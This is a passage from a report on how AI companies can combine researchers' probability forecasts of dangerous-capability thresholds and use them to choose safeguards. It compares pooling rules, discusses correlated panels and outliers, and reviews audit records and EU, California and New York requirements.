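A company can fill these gaps by contract. It can promise in writing that answering the panel's questions doesn't breach confidentiality, that it won't try to identify anyone, and that these promises still hold after someone leaves. The last point matters because OpenAI once threatened, in its exit agreements, to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this condition in 2024 after journalists reported it.

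No trial seems to have tested whether legal protection changes the probabilities that staff give. It should help most with the fear of dismissal, because a dismissal leaves evidence that a court can examine. The manager of a team of five could instead guess who gave the highest estimate and leave that person off the next project, and the reason would be very hard to prove.

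## Combining the estimates of several researchers

Suppose five researchers estimate the probability that their company's next model will cross its biology threshold at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The company usually needs one number to compare with its safety policy. That number can be as low as 5% or as high as 19%, depending on how the organisers combine, or pool, the estimates.

### One panel, four results

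The arithmetic mean adds up the answers and divides by the number of people:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*.

For this panel it is 19.4%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%.

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability *p* to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25, or one to four. It then multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

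The panel's pooled odds are 0.135, which is a probability of 11.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log odds) gives the same result.

Extremising pushes the pooled odds away from even by raising them to a power *a* greater than one, which is the same as multiplying the log odds by *a*:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^*a*.

With *a* = 1.5, the panel's 11.9% falls to 4.7%, which is lower than four of the five answers.

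Changing one answer at a time shows how differently these rules behave:

| Pool | Original answers | If the 60% were 90% | If the 2% were 0.02% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 19.4% | 25.4% | 19.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.9% | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| Extremised, *a* = 1.5 | 4.7% | 7.8% | 1.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the high answers. The 60% alone contributes 12 of its 19.4 points, while changing the most confident sceptic's answer from 2% to 0.02% barely affects it. The same change more than halves the geometric mean. If anyone answers 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others say, so organisers who use it have to set a lowest permitted answer. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, changed every 0% to 1% in a study of geopolitical forecasts. A 1% minimum would be too crude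 for a catastrophic capability, where a company may care a lot about the difference between 1% and 0.01%.

### When each rule is right

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is correct when one researcher's estimate is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and has no idea whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the event should happen 5.5% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%.

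In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when many rules for combining probabilities are exact. If two people start from the same prior probability and then see independent evidence, the correct combined odds are the product of their odds divided by the prior odds. The geometric mean of their odds is exact if both are reporting the same evidence, and also if their evidence is independent but both overstate it by doubling their log odds.

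The median mainly protects against mistakes, such as the wild starfish estimate in the Great Barrier Reef study. But it is the same whether the fifth researcher says 21% or 99%, which is a serious drawback if that researcher knows something the others don't.

The choice of rule matters much less for events with a probability near 50%. Tammet and colleagues prove that for any two forecasts, the mean, the geometric mean and the product of the odds all fall on the same side of 50%, so a company that acts at 50% would make the same decision under all three. At lower thresholds, the rules can lead to different decisions. In a simulation with independent evidence, where a review cost a fifth of the loss it prevented, averaging led to about 10% more avoidable cost than multiplying the odds.

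Safeguards against severe harm usually make sense even at probabilities well below 50%. If crossing the biology threshold unprepared would cost $1 billion, the mean implies an expected loss of $194 million and the extremised figure implies $47 million. A company deciding whether to spend $100 million on protection would therefore buy it if it used the mean but not if it used the extremised figure. Organisers should choose the rule for combining estimates before they see any answers, because otherwise managers can pick the one that suits them.

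### The case for extremising

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) supports moving combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, partly because random errors near the ends of the probability scale can only go far in one direction. If the evidence supports 2%, a careless researcher can overshoot by 30 percentage points but can't undershoot by more than two, so the mean drifts towards 50%. This affects the median and the geometric mean of odds much less, if at all.

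The other reason is that each person knows only part of what the group knows. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has an example in which two experts forecast the next toss of a coin that may be biased, with every bias equally likely. Each has seen one earlier toss come up heads, so each gives heads a probability of two thirds. That is right if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses, the coin has come up heads twice and the right answer is three quarters. Any average of their forecasts is still two thirds, but extremising it with *a* = 1.58 gives three quarters.

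*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, in a model where forecasters hold different pieces of information, moving their average slightly towards 0% or 100% is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. The proof covers only small adjustments.

### Away from what?

The usual extremising formula pushes the pooled probability away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction for a rare event. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the average should move up. Extremising away from 50% with *a* = 1.5 would lower it to 22%. If two forecasters each arrive at 30% from independent evidence, the right answer is 42%.

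Organisers can avoid this error by extremising away from the base rate. If *b* is the log odds of the base rate and *m* is the panel's average log odds, the result is

*b* + *a*(*m* − *b*).

With *a* = 1.5, the combined estimate for the five researchers is 17.8% if the base rate is 5% and 7.0% if the base rate is 30%, compared with 4.7% under the usual formula. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also builds the base rate into the pool and considers when organisers should do the opposite of extremising.

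For a first-of-a-kind capability, the best substitute for a base rate is probably the estimate that well-informed people would give without private evidence. Organisers could ask each researcher for that estimate as well as their actual probability, or get it from outside forecasters.

Overconfidence is another argument against extremising. If two researchers have independent evidence but both double their log odds, averaging their log odds gives the right answer, so the best value of *a* is one. Extremising would then make the combined estimate overconfident. Most experts in the seeded studies were overconfident, so AI lab researchers may well be too, although those studies tested ranges rather than probabilities of single events.

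### What the forecasting data show

Extremising has done well on questions about world events. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tests a formula with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. The formula was more accurate than several widely used rules.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compares up to 21 rules for combining predictions, using three datasets. In one, 25 people judged whether repeat studies would confirm social-science findings. The other two came from a US intelligence forecasting tournament.

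| Dataset | Questions | Share that came true | Brier scores, best to worst rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat studies | 25 | 52% | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Tournament, IDEA groups | 155 | 19% | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Tournament, Good Judgment Project | 304 | 26% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

In every dataset, an extremised mean was the best rule on at least three of four measures, while the plain mean was among the worst on at least two and the median on at least one. But the differences were small, and Hanea and colleagues did not consider any of them significant. They also tuned the extremised mean on the same questions they used to test it, which gave it an advantage over rules with nothing to tune.

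An extremising setting that works on one kind of question can give alarming results on another. For the repeat studies, Hanea and colleagues used a curve that would turn the five researchers' mean of 19.4% into 0.6%. The curve suited a dataset in which about half of the findings held up and the average forecast was usually on the right side of 50%. They warn that extremising will perform poorly where the average is often on the wrong side.

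For the five researchers, moving from 19.4% to 4.7% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen less than about 12% of the time, the midpoint of the two figures. The Brier score also treats a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad, but a company deciding on bioweapons safeguards should not. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that someone has to choose *a*, and a value that fits past data may not fit the next question. No company has published enough resolved forecasts from its researchers to choose *a* well.

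The 2022 study by Satopää and colleagues helps explain why the plain mean does poorly. The mean improves accuracy almost entirely by cancelling random errors, while prediction markets and more complex formulas also reduce shared bias and make better use of what different people know. Averaging treats all disagreement as noise, so it discards private information whenever people disagree because they know different things.

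### Averaging ranges

Researchers who forecast a quantity give quantiles, and organisers can combine these forecasts by averaging either the quantiles or the probabilities. Suppose one researcher's 90% range for the next model's score on a hacking test is 20% to 40%, and another's is 60% to 80%. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 40% to 60%, because the lower limits are averaged with each other and so are the upper limits. Averaging the probabilities means taking, for every possible score, each researcher's probability that the result will be lower, and averaging the two. If both researchers' beliefs follow bell curves, the combined 90% range is then about 22% to 78%.

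Averaging probabilities gives the wider range here because it includes the disagreement between the researchers. By that method, there is only a 5% chance that the score will be between 40% and 60%, the range given by averaging quantiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the second researcher had said 70% to 90%, averaging quantiles would still give a range 20 points wide.

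The usual group range in IDEA is also an average of the members' limits. For Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, this range was 33% to 63% before their discussion. Averaging their probabilities instead would have given a range of about 18% to 82%, which would have made it obvious that something was wrong.

Cooke compared the methods in 49 studies with seed questions:

| Method | Average calibration score | Average information score | Studies with a calibration score below 0.05 |
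| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging quantiles | 0.16 | 1.03 | 28 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.31 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Performance weighting | 0.54 | 1.01 | 3 |

The performance-weighted scores are inflated for the same reason as in the nuclear studies. The comparison between the other two methods is fair, and averaging quantiles clearly produced overconfident estimates.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found the opposite in professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, where the quantile average was better even when the probability average was already overconfident. One explanation may be that economists work from the same public statistics and give ranges that mostly overlap, so the extra width from averaging probabilities is less useful. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies were poorly calibrated. Forecasting what a new AI model can do is probably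 more like the problems in Cooke's studies than like forecasting quarterly growth, so a company that sets safeguards by the upper limit should average probabilities.

### Sixteen colleagues, or two

A panel from one company is less informative than its size suggests, because colleagues see the same results and talk to each other. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* people is about as accurate as the average of

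*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 16 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 16/8.5, or 1.9. Asking 160 people would raise it only to 1.99, and no number of colleagues could raise it above two.

This makes extremising risky, because the right amount depends on the correlation. Suppose the base rate is 10% and all 16 researchers say 20%. If each has weighed their own evidence correctly, and the errors follow bell curves, the right value of *a* for extremising away from the base rate is the equivalent number of independent people:

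| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent people | Correct pooled probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The same 16 answers can therefore justify anything from 20% to near certainty. If the organisers assume a correlation of 0.2 and it is really 0.8, they will report 74% when they should report 23%. They could estimate the correlation from the researchers' errors on seed questions, but they would need many questions about different models.

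Even a good estimate of the correlation may not be enough to combine forecasts correctly. Tammet and colleagues simulated two forecasters who each had one piece of shared evidence and one of their own. The best single value of *a* was 1.2, compared with 2 for fully independent evidence and 1 for identical evidence. No fixed value was right every time, because the correct adjustment depended on what the shared evidence was. Knowing which researchers had seen which test results would be more useful than a better formula.

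Discussion also affects how much to extremise. After a good IDEA discussion, everyone's second answer already reflects what the others have seen. Extremising the second answers would count the same evidence twice, so only the private first answers are candidates. Unless a company has a long record of its own, it would do better not to extremise at all, and to calculate both the mean and the geometric mean of odds. If the two are far apart, as they are for the five researchers, the organisers should find out why before relying on either.

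### Teams, companies and outsiders

Counting every person equally gives the largest team the most influence, even if its members know the same things. Suppose 12 people on a product team average 5%, and four people on a testing team average 30%. The mean of all 16 estimates is 11%, while the mean of the two team averages is 17.5%. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each team and none between teams, the product team provides as much information as 1.8 independent people, and the testing team as much as 1.6. Weighting the team averages by those numbers gives 16.6%, which is close to the 17.5% from weighting the teams equally. The organisers may still want to give the testing team more weight if only its members have used the model.

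Adding people from another company helps more than adding colleagues, if they can answer the same question. If the correlation is 0.5 within companies and 0.1 between them, eight people from each of two companies are worth about three independent people, compared with 1.9 for 16 people from one company. Researchers at different companies can answer the same questions about public benchmarks or the general pace of progress. But a researcher at one company knows little about another's unreleased model, so averaging across companies would mostly reduce the weight given to the people who have used it.

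A regulator might instead want to know whether any company's model will cross a threshold by June. Suppose the panels at three companies put the chance for their own model at 20%, 15% and 10%. The chance that at least one model crosses can't be lower than 20%, so the average, 15%, is too low. If the three events are independent, the chance is 39% (1 − 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90). But the companies use similar methods and chips, so a breakthrough at one makes a breakthrough at the others more likely, and the chance is probably between 20% and 39%.

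Outside forecasters have less information than a lab's researchers but fewer reasons to slant their answers. Suppose the forecasters say 10% and the researchers say 30%. If the researchers have read the forecasters' arguments and still say 30%, averaging the two to get 20% discards much of what the researchers know. But if the researchers' answers reflect enthusiasm for their own model, 20% may be more accurate than 30%.

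The organisers can investigate the gap between the insiders' and outsiders' estimates by showing the outsiders a company-approved summary of the private evidence. If the outsiders raise their estimate from 10% to 28%, the gap came mostly from the insiders' extra information, and the insiders' figure should get most of the weight. If they raise it only to 12%, either the two groups disagree about what the evidence means or the summary left out something important. Until the organisers know the reason for the gap, they should keep the two figures separate.

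### When one person says 90%

Suppose 15 researchers say 5% and one says 90%, because she has just watched the model break into a hardened system. The mean is 10.3%, the geometric mean of odds is 6.8% and the median is 5%. If the others would also say 90% after seeing what she saw, all three results are far too low. Pooling rules use only the numbers, so they would give the same results if she had said 90% because she misread the question.

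A lone high answer is often a mistake, as Elm's was in the hacking-test example. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* notes that differences in information can explain only a limited amount of disagreement, so extreme disagreement means that at least some of the answers contain errors, though the outlier may not be one of them.

Hanea and colleagues suggest that the median may have done poorly because people who keep an unusual estimate after an IDEA discussion can have good reasons for it. This explanation fits their limited evidence, since the median did slightly better than the mean in the Good Judgment Project data, where the groups had not followed IDEA.

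The organisers could agree in advance to investigate any single answer that changes the decision, since an hour's conversation is little trouble compared with a wrong decision about a dangerous model. Without the 60% answer, the first panel's mean would fall from 19.4% to 9.3%, so a company that adds safeguards at 15% would be adding them only because of one person's answer. The organisers should first check for a typing mistake or a different reading of the question, then ask what the person has seen and whether someone else can check it.

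Unusually low answers need as much scrutiny as unusually high ones, especially if the organisers use the geometric mean. Investigating only the high answers would repeat Anthropic's mistake with the Opus 4.6 survey. A researcher who says 0.02% may also know something decisive, for example that the alarming test result came from a leaked answer key.

If a researcher's estimate rests on evidence that the rest of the panel hasn't seen, and that evidence holds up, the organisers should show it to the whole panel and ask everyone for their estimates again. If the estimate rests on an opinion about evidence that everyone has already seen, the organisers can pool it like any other.

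Sometimes the company has to decide before anyone can check. It can then estimate the chance that the observation is real, and average the two cases by that chance instead of by the number of people on each side. If there is a one in three chance that the break-in happened as the researcher described, and everyone would say 90% if it did and 5% if it did not, the probability is

1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 5% = 33%.

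That is more than three times the panel's mean, although only one of the 16 researchers gave an answer above 5%.

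## Reporting an estimate and acting on it

To decide whether a probability is high enough to act on, a company has to compare it with the cost of acting. A safeguard is worth buying if

*p* × *a* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that a model crosses the threshold, *L* is the average loss if it crosses without the safeguard, *a* is the share of that loss the safeguard would avert, and *C* is its cost. If a safeguard costs 1 unit and would avert half of a 200-unit loss, it pays for itself when *p* is above 1%.

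With a cut-off that low, the five researchers whose answers about their company's biology threshold ranged from 2% to 60% would not need to agree on how to combine them, because every pooling rule gave at least 4.7%.

The loss is usually harder to estimate than the probability. The 200 units might represent a 2% chance that someone uses the model to cause a 10,000-unit catastrophe. If specialists in security or public health put that chance at 0.2% instead, the cut-off rises from 1% to 10%.

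When a company considers delaying a useful model, the benefits people would lose should count against the delay. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) says these benefits are hard to estimate and wants more work on measuring them before anyone weighs them against the risks.

A company pays for its own safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the loss from a catastrophe. If the company counts only a tenth of that loss, its cut-off for acting will be a probability of 10% when society would want 1%. This is a good reason for someone else to set the cut-off. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests one arrangement, in which developers estimate the risks and regulators compare the results with predefined limits.

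A company that follows the rule will often prepare for dangers that don't arrive. If it buys the 1-unit safeguard on 100 occasions when *p* is 2%, about 98 of the purchases will look wasted. The 100 purchases are still worthwhile, because together they cost 100 units and prevent, on average, 200 units of loss.

### Starting early enough

If safeguards take four months to build, the company needs to know the chance that a model will cross the threshold within four months. The chance that today's model has already crossed it can be a poor guide.

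Suppose researchers give today's model a 0.2% chance of being over the threshold, and give an 8% chance to a model that will finish training in three months. Suppose also that safeguards take four months to build, and that the company starts building them if the chance is above 1%. If the company asks only about today's model, it won't start. If the new model then turns out to be over the threshold, the company will have to hold it back for four months or use it without safeguards. If the company had started at once, the wait would have been one month.

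Safeguards that take four months to put in place can't help with a model that crosses the threshold next week. If much of the probability falls in the next few weeks, the company also needs something faster, such as pausing a training run or restricting who can use the model.

The company should also allow for the time until its next estimate. If the chance of crossing is a steady 0.2% a month, it is 0.8% over four months, which is below the cut-off. But if the company won't reconsider for a year, any safeguards it doesn't start now will be at least 16 months away, and the chance of crossing in that time is 3.2%.

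### Lohn's case against a single probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 17%. As many as four could have one, so the "Plausibility" of rolling a star is 67%. The difference between the two figures reflects your ignorance of the three unseen sides.

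Lohn puts the probability at one in three, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. This assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If each hidden side instead has an even chance of carrying a star, the probability is 42%.

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). Two researchers who both say 25% could therefore mean very different things. Written as [*C*, *N*, *I*], one's view might be [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, and the other's [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence either way.

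Combining experts shows the method's appeal and its main weakness. Suppose two experts with independent evidence assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement that it will happen and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement that it won't. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief in a catastrophe is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

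The results change greatly if the experts' remaining weight is ignorance:

| What the experts' other 85% and 80% mean | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty, but the analyst gives each expert only 30% reliability (either rule) | 8% | 58% to 59% |
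| Ignorance (either rule) | 32% | 100% |

Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume independent evidence, which colleagues at one company rarely have. For experts who have read the same evidence, he recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling. With 30% reliability, logarithmic pooling gives a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 75%.

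The company still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. For the researcher with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, so a 1% cut-off falls between them. The company has to choose what share *w* of the ignorance *I* to count as danger, and should buy if *C* + *wI* is above the cut-off, which here means *w* above about 0.9%. But choosing *w* amounts to choosing a probability for the part nobody knows about, which makes *C* + *wI* a single probability.

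Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This is good advice, because the answers help a company decide whether to run more tests. More testing could greatly change the view of the researcher who knows almost nothing, but not the view of the one who has nothing left to learn. If the tests take two weeks and the safeguards take four months, the company can start both at once.

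His criticism applies more to the chance of a catastrophe than to a model's next test score, which researchers can forecast from past results. He also concedes that people have had more practice estimating probabilities, and that nobody knows which kind of answer would be more accurate.

### Planning without probabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues against planning around the most likely threats. Influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The paper proposes asking what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises. Under a "no-regret" rule, the government favours measures that would help without backfiring in any crisis. Under an insurance rule, it pays only for protection against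 the worst cases.

In their pilot, most such rules ranked the measures in nearly the same order, but this is weak evidence because they had rated only 13 of 65 measures. The approach makes sense for preparations that take little effort, such as deciding in advance who can order a model's shutdown. It is less useful for deciding whether to delay a release at great expense, because that decision depends on how likely the danger is.

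They also see promise in "if-then commitments", under which a company must act when a test shows that its model has crossed a threshold. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. But if the safeguards take four months to put in place, the test result comes too late. The company would need an earlier trigger, such as a lower test score, and would have to forecast how long models take to get from that score to the threshold.

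### A record that outsiders can check

A company that publishes only "8% within four months" gives outsiders no way to tell whether the figure came from careful work or a show of hands. A fuller record would let them check most of the process:

| What to record | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- |
| The exact question, its deadline and any rewording | Whether the published summary answers the question that staff saw |
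| Who received the question, who answered, and what access each person had to the model | Whether the panel included people who had used the model |
| Each person's first and revised answers | Whether discussion or follow-up moved answers in one direction |
| The reasons for each answer | Whether anyone misread the question or had evidence that others lacked |
| Results on seed questions | Whether the panel's ranges tend to be too narrow |
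| The pooling rule, and when the organisers chose it | Whether the arithmetic is right and the choice came before the answers |
| The highest and lowest answers, with replies to them | Whether the combined figure hides a serious disagreement |
| What the company removed, and why | How much of the argument is missing |
| The cut-off and the decision | Whether the company followed its own rule |

The public version can use codenames, and the company can show any details that would identify someone only to an outside reviewer.

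### Checking confidential evidence

Outsiders can recalculate the pooled figure, and score the forecasts once the results are public, without seeing any confidential evidence. The company can also publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the complete record, on the day it makes the estimate. If the company later changes even one answer, the record will no longer match the code. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since that day, but the company could still have falsified it before publishing the code.

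A reviewer with access can compare the record with what staff remember saying. Suppose a company has misreported three of 16 answers. A reviewer who asks five of the 16 people, chosen at random, has a 71% chance of finding at least one error. Asking eight people raises the chance to 90%.

The reviewer can also judge whether the removed material supports the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's redacted evidence. The company should agree beforehand that the reviewer may publish that judgement, even if the evidence stays secret. Nobody can verify that the company showed the reviewer everything, or that the researchers believed what they said.

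Companies' internal auditors could do some of this work, but few companies seem to plan for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero on involving internal auditors. It also found that discretionary wording in the companies' safety policies limited what regulators could verify.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a forecast. AI companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what models can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

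The code lets a company give its estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, so it could write "six to 18 months" without giving any probability. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies, but it does not have to ask its own researchers. It can also estimate harm in words alone, such as "unlikely".

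METR (2025) drafted a more demanding form for the timeline as part of an example safety policy. A company fills in the probability of exceeding its current tier within a chosen number of months, along with the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the date. Readers can check these against each other. For example, "8% within four months" is inconsistent with a 10th percentile of three months, which implies at least a 10% chance within four. The form also has spaces for a justification, assumptions and uncertainties, but not for who gave the estimates or how much they disagreed.

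The code's rules on acting fit well with an allowance for lead time. Companies must take measures before proceeding if a risk is unacceptable or will foreseeably become so "soon". The rule doesn't define "soon" in months, so a company could sensibly define it as the time its safeguards take to build. Companies must also leave a safety margin that reflects the uncertainties in their assessments, and the code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A company that had scored its researchers' earlier forecasts could use those scores to set this margin.

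Companies define the tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, notes that companies have to do this in advance, so they can't change their tolerance just before a release. The EU's AI Office sees the safety policies and the reports on each model unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions, but the public may get only a summary.

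Neither California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) nor New York's RAISE Act requires a timeline or a probability. Both laws require large developers to publish the thresholds they use and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", but neither sets a minimum probability.

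Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A full record of its researchers' answers would help a company show that its public summary was reasonable. If a company redacts a document it is legally required to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Outsiders can therefore learn what kind of evidence was withheld, though not necessarily what it showed.

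The final New York law leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts but gives the state more room to add requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the office in charge to consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask companies how likely their models are to cross each threshold before the safeguards are ready.
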